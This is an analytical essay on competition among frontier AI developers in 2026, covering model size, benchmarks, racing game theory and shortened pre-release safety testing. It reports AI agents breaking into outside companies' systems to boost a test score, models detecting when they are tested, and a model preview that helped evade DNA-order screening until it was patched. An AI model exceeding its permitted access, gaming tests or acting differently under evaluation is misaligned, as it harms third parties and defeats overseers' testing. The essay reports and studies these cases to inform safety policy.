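Once a company has bought or reserved computing power, it needs revenue to pay for it. TMTPost puts the expected capital spending of the five biggest US technology companies at $779 billion for 2026, and OpenAI's own compute budget for the year at about $50 billion. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending by late October, including leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion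 to the AI build-out* (2026). Mills cites a Goldman Sachs forecast of more than $7 trillion spent on AI over five years, and says that frontier developers will have to outpace their competitors to make a profit on it.

Customers are free to leave. Models on Vercel's gateway have a half-life of six weeks, so a developer with a thirty-year lease cannot rely on revenue from this year's model to cover it and has to keep releasing new models.

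Chinese developers went through one such cycle in the summer of 2026. Moonshot released K3 in July, and within days Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max, which it put on sale on 2 August. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Alibaba made Qwen3.8-Max's parameters downloadable. It had previously kept its most capable models closed while Moonshot and Z.ai took turns leading in open-weight models, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*.

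All these pressures push developers to release a better model quickly. They lead to a larger one only when adding size is the cheapest way to improve the model, or when investors and the press still treat size as a sign of quality.

### National rivalry and export controls

Governments add to the pressure. President Trump wrote in September 2026 that "Whoever wins AI, WINS!", and ruled out slowing the industry down. Several of the models in the table, from Wu Dao 2.0 and HyperCLOVA in 2021 to Mistral Large 4, were national projects or were marketed in national terms. *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead* (Stanciuc, 2026) presents a company's product launch in its headline as a contest between Europe and China.

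The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, which should limit the size of Chinese models. Mixture-of-experts designs soften that limit, because a developer short of chips can still announce a very large model if few of its parameters are active. Chang (2026), in *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown*, cites a brokerage report that Chinese developers are moving quickly to trillion-parameter models and adapting them fully to domestic chips.

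In June 2026 the Trump administration restricted foreign access to leading American models. Chang reports that Anthropic responded by suspending global access to Mythos and Fable. This gave companies outside the United States a practical reason to want a strong model that no foreign government could switch off. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* that Mistral aimed Large 4 at those customers. The restrictions may therefore have created demand for large models elsewhere.

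Chang's article also calls parameters "a primary measure" of an AI's capabilities, which helps explain why companies keep announcing their parameter counts. Alibaba, one of the companies in the race, owns the *South China Morning Post*, which published the article.

### Whether size still decides the contest

Mistral Large 4 is a good test of how much size helps, because its size is public and independent testers have measured its performance. In early October the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 38 on an index that combines many benchmarks. Downing (2026), in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, reported that this score put it behind open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek. After Mistral finished training it, the model came tenth of 23 on a revised version of the index, according to Maier (2026), in *Le Chonk on the Scales*. A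 trillion parameters were enough to make it the best open-weight model from outside China, but not to put it at the top of the index.

On specialised tests, the largest open model often scores lower than smaller ones. The next table uses results that Mistral published when it released Large 4's parameters on 29 October. FrontierCode tests whether a project's maintainers would accept a model's code, Terminal-Bench covers work at a command line, and the Cyber Index covers finding and repairing security flaws.

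| | Total parameters | FrontierCode 2.0 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Cyber Index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 17.3% | 21% | 41% |
| Mistral Large 4 | about 1.05 trillion | 19.7% | 41% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 284 billion in V4-Flash | 19.3% | 31% | 57% |

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash belongs to DeepSeek's line of small, cheap models, and the previous version had a tenth as many parameters as K3. It still won on all three tests. Mistral chose which results to publish, and K3 was about three months older than the others, which is a long time in this field. But if three months of newer training can outweigh a tenfold difference in size, then size doesn't have much effect on performance.

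Mistral gave Large 4 about three more weeks of reinforcement learning between its preview and its full release, which improved the model without making it larger. Its Terminal-Bench score rose from 28% to 41%, while it used 30% fewer output tokens.

Rankings also change with the test. On Epoch AI's measure of cyber ability, GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model in mid-October, six to seven months behind the best closed models. On the Cyber Index it scored 36%, below Kimi K3 and its own smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash. Refusals can affect scores as much as skill does. Maier points out that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored close to zero on one of the cyber tests because they refused the task.

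Size seems to help with remembering facts. In Li's data, the total parameter count of mixture-of-experts models explained 79% of the variation in factual recall, while the active count explained only 51%. Li also found that recall of obscure facts had not improved between 2023 and April 2026 among open models of the same size, and Benjamin and Lawrence confirmed this after trying several ways to disprove it. Scores on reasoning and programming tests rose sharply over the same period. A company that wants a model to recall more obscure facts may still have to make it larger or give it retrieval, while better training can improve its programming without increasing its size.

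Moonshot itself says that K3 trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, but no outsider can tell how much of the gap comes from size. Epoch AI's figures show that the leading companies are spending far more on compute, but not how much of that goes into larger models rather than longer training, experiments or serving customers.

Developers now advertise scores and efficiency at least as prominently as size. Mistral's main claim for Large 4 as a coding agent is that it roughly matches GLM-5.3 with 47% fewer tokens per task. But scores also have weaknesses. Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026) reports that Large 4 dropped from 38 to 25 when Artificial Analysis revised its index on 27 October so that 60% of the tests were private or had secret answers. Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 58, and the gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight ones grew from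 12 points to 26. The private tests may simply be harder, but the uneven drop also suggests that some developers had been training with the public tests in mind.

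## The argument that racing lowers safety effort

A developer trying to release its next model before a rival can save time by testing less. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) examines how much teams could cut their precautions if the first very powerful AI were worth much more than the second. The paper's model leaves out nearly everything about real companies, but it explains why teams might make these cuts even when they fully understand the danger.

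### Two teams in a race

Each team has a capability c, which covers its talent, money and other resources, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins by building the first AI. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of the other teams' precautions.

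A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e is the team's "enmity" towards its rivals. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by dropping below s − D. Its AI would then succeed with a probability of about s − D, which is also its expected payoff. If it holds back, the leader wins and the follower expects s(1 − e). The follower therefore has no reason to overtake as long as:

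s − D ≤ s(1 − e), or s ≤ D / e

The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it chooses s = D/e, capped at 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and e = 1, the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the follower a reason to overtake is 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. With e = 0.4, that level rises to 0.5. The follower would then have to drop to 0.3 to overtake, for an expected payoff of 0.3, which is the same as it gets by holding back (0.5 × 0.6).

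The leader's safety depends on the size of its lead, not on how capable it is. Two teams that are exactly level take no precautions, however capable they are. The lack of safety also leaves both teams worse off. In the example with e = 0.4, the leader's expected payoff is 0.5 and the follower's is 0.3. If the follower could make a binding promise not to overtake, the leader could choose total safety, and the payoffs would double to 1 and 0.6.

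### More teams and better information

Armstrong and colleagues extended the calculation to any number of teams and to teams that know less about each other. The table shows the probability of disaster, calculated with their formulas for capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2.

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
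| No one's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Extra teams make disaster more likely throughout the table. When everyone's capability is known, the risk rises because the best two of five teams tend to be closer in capability than two teams would be if they were the only ones. Extra teams lower the risk in only one case, when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than precautions. Only weak teams cut corners then, and the best of five is seldom weak. If capabilities run from 0 to 6 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%.

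Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information increases the danger. A team that knows nothing about any team's capability has to choose one safety level for every situation, whereas a leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. Knowing everyone's capability is usually more dangerous than knowing only one's own, though the opposite can be true when both enmity and the importance of capability are low.

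In 2013, they thought real teams were close to the top row, because no one knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers now know much more about where they stand, because testing firms rank each new model soon after its release.

### Why drug companies don't race to the bottom

Being first to market is valuable in many industries that still test their products thoroughly. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) give the example of pharmaceuticals in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three were at OpenAI. They think the most plausible explanation for the testing is that regulation, liability and customers make drug companies pay for more of the harm that unsafe products cause.

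They expected all three to work less well for AI. Customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it. A court can't recover more than a company owns, so if a disaster would already bankrupt a company, it has little extra financial reason to prevent one a hundred times worse. Regulators also struggle to measure risk, and companies can move to another country.

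Competition then turns weak incentives into a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all kept up their precautions, but each expects to gain by cutting its own. Askell and colleagues say companies are more likely to cooperate when they trust each other and share large gains from doing so. Cooperation is also more likely if a company that cooperates loses little when a rival doesn't, if the rival gains little, and if everyone suffers when none of them cooperate. Cooperation here means maintaining an acceptable level of safety work, so companies can cooperate and still compete on everything else.

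Safety work may well speed up development to some extent, as when testers find a fault that would have caused weeks of delay later. Even so, racing puts pressure on the safety budget if spending the same money elsewhere would speed up development more.

Askell and colleagues were less sure that being first matters so much. Companies that enter later can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and AI may be a race with no finishing line. A company in such a race still wants to stay ahead, but it doesn't lose everything if it comes second one year. Their analysis therefore covers the more pessimistic cases, in which the first company has at least a moderate advantage.

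### Changing the assumptions

Several later models don't assume a single prize. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), two teams share a fixed benefit in proportion to their speed. A team that skips precautions goes faster, but customers may find out and reject its product, leaving it with nothing. If skipping precautions doubles a team's speed, its share against a careful rival rises from a half to two thirds. Leaving aside the cost of precautions, skipping them raises the team's expected share only if the chance of exposure is below 25%. Exposure therefore has to be reasonably likely, though not certain, to deter a team, and outsiders rarely see which tests a developer left out.

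*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the 2013 model by letting the single winner share the prize. In the earlier example with D = 0.2 and e = 1, if the winner promises a third of the prize to the loser, the follower also has something to lose from a disaster. The leader can then raise its safety level from 0.2 to 0.4 without being overtaken. At that level, overtaking gives the follower a 0.2 chance of keeping two thirds of the prize, which has the same expected value as holding back for a 0.4 chance of receiving one third.

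The risk also falls when safety precautions set a team back less in the race. In the 2013 model, this corresponds to a wider range of capabilities, because precautions then take away a smaller part of a team's score. With two teams, full information and e = 1, doubling the range from 1 to 2 cuts the probability of disaster from 67% to 42%.

The effect of cheaper computing power is harder to predict, because developers can use the extra power for safety tests as well as for faster development. If they use most of it for development, the race could become more dangerous.

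*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the incentive to go too fast into a preference for earlier profits, harm that falls on others, and the contest itself. The first two would remain without rivals, because a monopolist would still want its profits early and would still not bear all the harm from a disaster. Speed can also benefit society enough to justify some risk, and *To regulate or not* (2019) treats when teams will skip precautions separately from when skipping them harms social welfare.

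The largest departure from the 2013 model is letting companies respond to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. If the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies where neither firm can gain by changing only its own. At intermediate risk, both racing and holding back are possible equilibria, and at high risk only holding back is.

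The firms in this model count only their own lost profits, so they may tolerate more risk than the public would. When the risk is constant, two level firms earn more by racing forever than by keeping pace with safety research if the yearly hazard is below:

(1 − g) × (α − β)

Here g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of top development speed, and α − β is the rate at which each firm's profits grow when both race. If safety research moves at half of top development speed and profits grow by 10% a year, the threshold is about a 5% chance of disaster each year. Below that, both firms would do better by racing, even if they could trust each other completely.

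Faster safety research makes it easier for the firms to avoid racing, but racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research moves almost as fast as development.

Fudenberg and Koh's conclusion about information is nearly the opposite of the 2013 model's. They find that firms are less likely to hold back when they can hide their progress, because a firm can then build a large lead before its rival notices. The teams in the 2013 model choose once and can't respond, so information only shows the leader how close its rival is. Real developers can respond within months, so the newer result is the better guide to whether they should disclose their unreleased models.

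*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also provides some evidence of how people behave in such a race. Participants responded to their opponent's previous choice, and those who had fallen behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. Their attitude to risk did not fully explain their choices. Executives with lawyers, boards and reputations may act differently, but the result suggests that companies trailing in the race deserve at least as much scrutiny as the leaders.

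### How the argument's supporters put it in 2026

By 2026, many people at the companies were describing their own position this way. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier developers, says that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, as writing that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously.

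Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. In his account, many people at OpenAI had not absorbed how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no one else would act responsibly.

That belief can drive a race even without enmity. Suppose a team has e = 0, so it would be just as happy for a rival to succeed, but it thinks the rival's AI has only a 30% chance of being safe. It would rather win itself whenever its own AI has a better than 30% chance of being safe. If each team underestimates the other's precautions, both can justify cutting their own while sincerely trying to reduce the danger.

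*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing serves the racer's own interests. It agrees that racing sacrifices some safety, but argues that supporters overestimate the benefits of winning and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too.

Coxon's evidence is mostly about incentives. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but said that people under pressure to race "have to cut corners". He had been at the company for only four months. He left two months before his shares would have vested, so resigning cost him money, although he still had equity in OpenAI.

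Others who had worked on safety at Anthropic supported parts of his account. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team there, said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, says that competition leads every frontier company to underinvest in safety because the penalty for falling behind is too great. These judgments are informed, but they don't measure how much testing any company has cut, which has to be checked against the record of its releases.

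Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and leads the AI Futures Project, a small research non-profit. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) told US senators that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing to automate AI research, and guessed that there was about a 50% chance it would be automated by the end of 2028. If he is right, the 2013 assumption of a single decisive prize becomes more realistic, because a company with automated researchers could use them to extend its lead.

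Kokotajlo also described a danger that the 2013 model leaves out by assuming that teams know exactly how safe their AI is. He thinks real developers are unusually likely to believe they have solved a problem when they have only patched it, partly because models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. A hurried company could then choose what it considers a high safety level and badly overestimate how safe its AI is.

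Kokotajlo wants much more transparency and a shift of computing power away from AI research. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use around half of their computing power for this research, and suggested lowering that to, for example, 10%. The shift would slow the race and free computing power for safety research and customers.

Lifland's organisation doesn't think the United States can solve the problem alone. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) calls for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to race anyway, the organisation would want development to resume "as slowly as possible without losing to China". Even committed opponents of racing therefore accept that a rival's behaviour limits how far one side can slow down.

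Bengio rejects that reasoning more firmly in his open letter of 8 October, *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026). He dismisses both the claim that the United States must build such systems before China does and each company's claim that only it would use the technology morally, arguing that no country or company is ready to build them safely. He also argues that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

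Bengio has an interest in where these researchers go, since he founded LawZero, a non-profit trying to build safer AI that wants to recruit them. He acknowledges that people inside the companies have information and resources that outsiders lack. If the most cautious researchers leave and others quickly replace them, the companies could move just as fast with less internal resistance. His advice works best if enough people leave to delay the next model, or if they achieve more at places like LawZero than they could have by staying.

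## The argument that competition and safety are compatible

Many people who welcome competition between developers expect it to make AI safer, or at least no more dangerous than slowing down would. They give several different reasons, and a reader can accept one and reject the rest.

### Customers, courts and insurers

David Sacks, who was the White House's AI czar until March 2026 and now co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, thinks market pressure and product liability already keep developers careful. In September he told Anthropic and OpenAI that they were free to slow down but should stop asking for an approval process to replace liability (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). A bank won't keep paying for an agent that moves money without permission, and the developer could lose both the customer and a lawsuit,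 so testing becomes part of making a product that sells.

Competition works best against faults that harm the buyer and show up quickly. Vercel's figures on how quickly customers change models suggest that they can soon drop a faulty one. They can also leave just as quickly when a release is late, which is much easier to notice than a missing test.

Buyers also see only the finished product. Benton, who was about to join the independent evaluator METR, points out that a company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. Outside evaluators could help, but Mills reports that some have industry ties close enough to make people doubt their independence.

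From 9 December 2026, the EU will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person will have to prove a defect and the harm it caused, but not carelessness. That should help with ordinary claims, but it does much less about a catastrophe big enough to bankrupt the company. Suppose a precaution costs $3 billion and lowers the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. On average, it saves the public $10 billion. If the company is worth $1 trillion, it saves the owners at most $1 billion, so they have no financial reason to pay for it.

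A smaller disaster could also cause more damage than a developer can readily pay for. Anthropic's chief executive warns in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that a group of misaligned agents might soon be able to take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's cash on hand at $131 billion.

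Insurers could in theory inspect developers and charge careless ones more. In 2026 many moved towards refusing the risk instead. In July, insurers were preparing to exclude AI (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). By September, a standard exclusion for generative AI was on thousands of US general liability policies (Rosanes, 2026, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*). The head of the insurance broker Marsh warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). These policies apply more to businesses that use AI than to the companies that build it. A business without cover may look harder for a safe model, but it has no insurance prices to help it identify one.

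Investors also price in only what they themselves stand to lose, which may be a small part of the total risk. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's filing for its share sale mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing has little about the risks to people other than investors.

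Sales figures could help show how far market discipline extends. If customers leave a developer whose agents have harmed a third party, it extends further than sceptics think. Lower insurance premiums for well-tested models would be stronger evidence, because an insurer would be staking money on its ability to tell safer models from riskier ones.

### A careful developer at the front

Anthropic has always defended building the kind of model it worries about. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains that some of the most serious dangers may appear only in models near human level, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that researchers need to see how those methods change as models grow. The company also expected that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models could prove it.

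The other half of the argument is that a competitive company can influence its rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy good practices in order to compete. When recruits join Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He admits that a company has more influence when it leads, and that leading also speeds up the whole field.

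Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning it and questions whether the industry should regulate itself. Mowshowitz interprets the share-sale filing to mean that Anthropic won't slow down alone and will lose to its rivals unless its AI can improve itself. Bengio quotes Coxon's description of an "atmosphere of almost resignation" among colleagues who have accepted that the race is happening and try to make their own work as safe as possible. These colleagues don't seem to expect much influence over the rest of the industry.

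In September 2026 Amodei wrote that slowing down in 2023 to work on alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria, because the models were too weak. Yet in 2023 Anthropic argued that safety research needed frontier models. Both statements could be true if the early safety work mainly built tools and expertise, but then it is harder to say how much safety researchers gained from working with frontier models in those years.

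Some evidence suggests that rivals follow Anthropic's example on safety. In September Anthropic promised outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and later that month the leading developers signed a voluntary White House accord that, according to Amodei, recommends similar steps for the industry. However, the accord followed an alarming security incident at OpenAI, which may have mattered more than Anthropic's example. The argument would be stronger if competitors adopted expensive safety practices before a law or a scandal pushed them to, and if the benefit outweighed any harm from their releasing models faster when Anthropic moves ahead.

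Bengio's LawZero tests the research half of the argument. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work. If it makes real progress on safe design without competing for the lead, being a leading developer will look less necessary for safety research.

### Finding faults while they are small

Supporters of frequent release expect users to find faults that testers miss. If each model is only slightly stronger than the last, those faults should do limited damage, and everyone can learn from them before the next release. If progress is steady, a developer that releases monthly takes steps one twelfth as large as one that releases yearly. On this reasoning, a long pause would be dangerous because it would end in a large jump in capability.

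The size of the jump after a pause depends on what the company stops doing. If it stops releasing models but keeps training them, the public eventually gets all the unreleased progress at once. If it also stops training, less progress builds up, though chips and ideas still accumulate. If chip supply keeps growing at its current rate, a developer with the same share of it could resume after a year's pause with a training run about 2.5 times as large as before the pause. The developer would be no further ahead than if it had not paused, but it would have skipped the models in between. It could avoid much of this problem by resuming with smaller runs.

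In mid-2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. No one was hurt and the damage was minor, but Sam Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause its own training. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes him as saying that developers may have to pace themselves so that society has time "to harden". The accident fits the idea that people learn from small failures. But it happened during a test, so the lesson did not depend on a public release, and Altman took it as a reason to allow more time.

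Frequent release also requires developers to fix faults quickly enough to keep up. If they take twelve weeks to find and fix a fault but release a new model every six, two newer models will be out by the time the fix is ready. Some faults may also not appear in a mild form first. Anthropic warned in 2023 that the worst situations might look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist.

A log of serious faults could show how well frequent release works. It would record who found each fault, whether an earlier model had a milder form of it, and how long the repair took. The case for frequent release would be strong if users had found most of the faults early and developers had fixed them before the next model.

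### Rival countries

In January 2026, Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said the United States could "lose the AI race" through too much pessimism (Bove, 2026, *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*). He has since dismissed fears of harm from AI as "a panic" in an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. The argument is that if America slows down and China doesn't, less careful developers will build the strongest models and American precautions will count for little. Amodei accepts part of this. He rejects a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, but he still wants to slow down.

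Rivalry is a much better argument against a long pause by one country than against a short period of testing. On Epoch AI's measure of cyber ability, the best closed models were only six to seven months ahead of China's GLM-5.3 in October. A single three-month delay would use up about half of that lead. Delaying every new generation by three months would use up all of it after two generations, unless testing overlapped with other work or Chinese developers also slowed down.

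Bengio recalls that in 1946 the United States offered to put the atomic bomb under international control, and that the plan collapsed within a year because neither side would leave the race first. He tells the story as a warning, though a sceptic could use it to argue that rivals won't cooperate. The best evidence would come from American developers adopting a limited, checkable delay and seeing whether Chinese developers match it or use it to catch up. It also matters whether American developers are more careful than Chinese ones, which Bengio does not take for granted.

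### Who can afford the rules

Sacks's charge of "regulatory capture", in which rules come to serve the companies they are supposed to restrain, is a separate argument that would apply even if China had no AI industry. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a capture strategy "based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state regulation that was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He repeated the charge a year later, when Amodei outlined federal legislation. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his main reason, that the requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but the makers of many small custom models cannot.

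Fixed compliance costs burden small companies more than large ones. If compliance costs $5 million, that is 0.05% of revenue for a company earning $10 billion and all the revenue of one earning $5 million. It could put a firm that makes specialised models for a few hundred hospitals out of business.

Lawmakers can avoid much of this by exempting smaller models. Pretraining Kimi K2.5, for example, took less compute than the EU's threshold for systemic risk. But VandeHei and Allen write that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially ones that anyone can download and alter, so an exemption leaves some of the danger in place.

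In an earlier round of this dispute, Amodei replied that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow frontier companies down, and that the effect of regulation depends on what it contains (Fortune, 2026). That is a fair answer, and it means people have to judge each bill by its thresholds and costs rather than by Anthropic's motives, since a rule could help Anthropic and still reduce risk.

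### Letting everyone inspect the models

Akshay Krishnaswamy, chief architect at the software company Palantir, told Mills that open models are one way to scale AI safely. Anyone with enough computing power can test an open-weight model without asking its developer, and try to fix any problems they find. Thomson Reuters, for example, made Qwen3.5 more politically neutral through further training.

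The original Qwen3.5, however, is still available unchanged. A repair helps only the people who choose the repaired copy, and someone else can use the same freedom to train the safeguards out. The developer can't recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it. Parameters are also much harder to inspect than ordinary source code, because nobody can read them line by line to learn what the model will do.

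Kimi K3 made these questions more urgent. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes it as a model with frontier-level performance that anyone can download. Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes Anthropic's concern about models being "misused to carry out cyberattacks or biological attacks", along with its statement that it has never called for a ban on open weights. To decide between the two sides, researchers would need to compare open and closed models of similar strength by how many serious faults outsiders found, how many users switched to repaired versions and how much harm people did with altered ones.

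### Is it an arms race?

Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), objects to the term "arms race". In CNAS's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile, and that military competition over it doesn't meet the traditional definition of an arms race. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez, Scharre says that countries are really competing to adopt the technology well. AI accounts for only about 1% of the US defence budget, according to the summary.

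Scharre is writing about armed forces, so his objection applies to companies only by analogy, but the analogy is useful. Britain and Germany more than doubled their output per person between 1830 and 1890 by industrialising early, while Russia's grew by 7%. Both countries gained, whereas the 2013 model of an AI race has a single prize. If several companies can likewise gain from AI, they have less reason to take risks to come first.

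The label "race" doesn't determine how companies behave, though. Scharre himself warns that countries could cut corners on testing merely because they believe they are in a race. He had argued in CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) that falling behind was not the real danger. It would help to know whether companies that take an early lead keep it. If followers regularly catch up within months, a leader loses less than it may fear by testing for an extra month.

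### What the arguments justify

People often use these arguments to defend fast releases, but most of them support something narrower.

| Argument | Does it support fast release? | Is it consistent with mandatory testing for all? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Market discipline | Yes, where buyers and courts can detect the harm | Yes, and published results would help buyers choose |
| Careful developer at the front | Only as far as income and influence require | Yes |
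| Gradual release | Yes, if repairs keep pace | Yes, if the tests are quick |
| National rivalry | It supports fast development more than release | Yes, if testing takes much less time than the lead |
| Regulatory capture | No, it concerns the cost of rules | Only if small firms can afford the tests |
| Openness | It supports releasing parameters, at any speed | Yes, because no one can recall a downloaded model |

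Sacks opposes an approval process, which would let a government block a release. A law could instead require every developer to run tests and publish the results, and leave the rest to customers and courts.

National rivalry can even be a reason not to release a model, because competitors can train their own models on its answers. Anthropic has called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale" copying of this kind.

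The research argument supports having access to strong models, but not necessarily selling them. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and at first used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It released Claude to the public after the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. A company could still keep a model for research, but training now costs far more, and someone other than customers would have to pay for it.

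## What happened to safety review before release

If competition reduces testing, the effect should show in the weeks before a launch, when a developer decides how long to test a model and how much to publish about it. Outsiders can often find out when testers received a model, when its system card appeared and whether the company postponed the launch. Most of the well-documented cases come from OpenAI, partly because journalists have followed it closely, so a long list of its problems doesn't show that it is the least careful developer.

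### Testing times since GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. The company said it had spent six months making the model safer, with help from more than 50 outside experts. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers of a newer OpenAI model, o3, had less than a week to test it before its planned launch. A GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that some of that model's dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. Summarising the reports, The Decoder wrote that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety review since GPT-4.

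OpenAI's explanation was that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. That is believable, because software can now do checks that would once have taken a large team. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, for example, the company simulated how the model would handle more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But automation works best on faults that someone already knows to look for. If a dangerous ability takes people two months of experimenting to discover, running the known tests faster won't reveal it.

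"Six months" and "less than a week" also measure different periods. OpenAI's six months covers most of the time between the end of GPT-4's training and its release, while the later figure is how long some individual testers had. A fair comparison needs the same start and end points for both models, but few testers publish those dates.

SecureBio, an organisation that tests whether models could help someone make a biological weapon, does. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives these dates:

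| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since access began |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 26 October | SecureBio receives the model | 0 |
| 30 October | It reports its first findings | 4 |
| 6 November | OpenAI supplies updated versions | 11 |
| 13 November | SecureBio delivers its final report | 18 |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases the model | 22 |

The early findings included a serious weakness. Companies that make DNA to order screen orders for dangerous sequences, and in one test, SecureBio asks a model to help get around that screening. OpenAI trains its models to refuse such requests and also runs separate programs, called classifiers, that block them. With the classifiers off, earlier models had refused every request in the test, but the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%.

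After SecureBio reported this weakness, OpenAI supplied a version of the model that refused all of the requests. The classifiers had blocked every request, so ordinary users would have needed a way past them to get this help. The weakness still mattered because of the model's extensive knowledge of biology. It scored about 61% on a test of practical virology, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%.

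In this case, four days of testing found an important fault, and the remaining eighteen days left time to repair it. That supports OpenAI's claim that good tests can be quick. But SecureBio had built its test before the model arrived, so the case provides little evidence about dangers that don't yet have a test.

OpenAI's release schedule leaves little time for open-ended exploration. The company published safety documents for new or updated models on 3 September, 22 September, 7 October, 26 October and 17 November, an average of 19 days apart. SecureBio's review took 18 days, nearly as long as the average gap.

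### Late and missing documents

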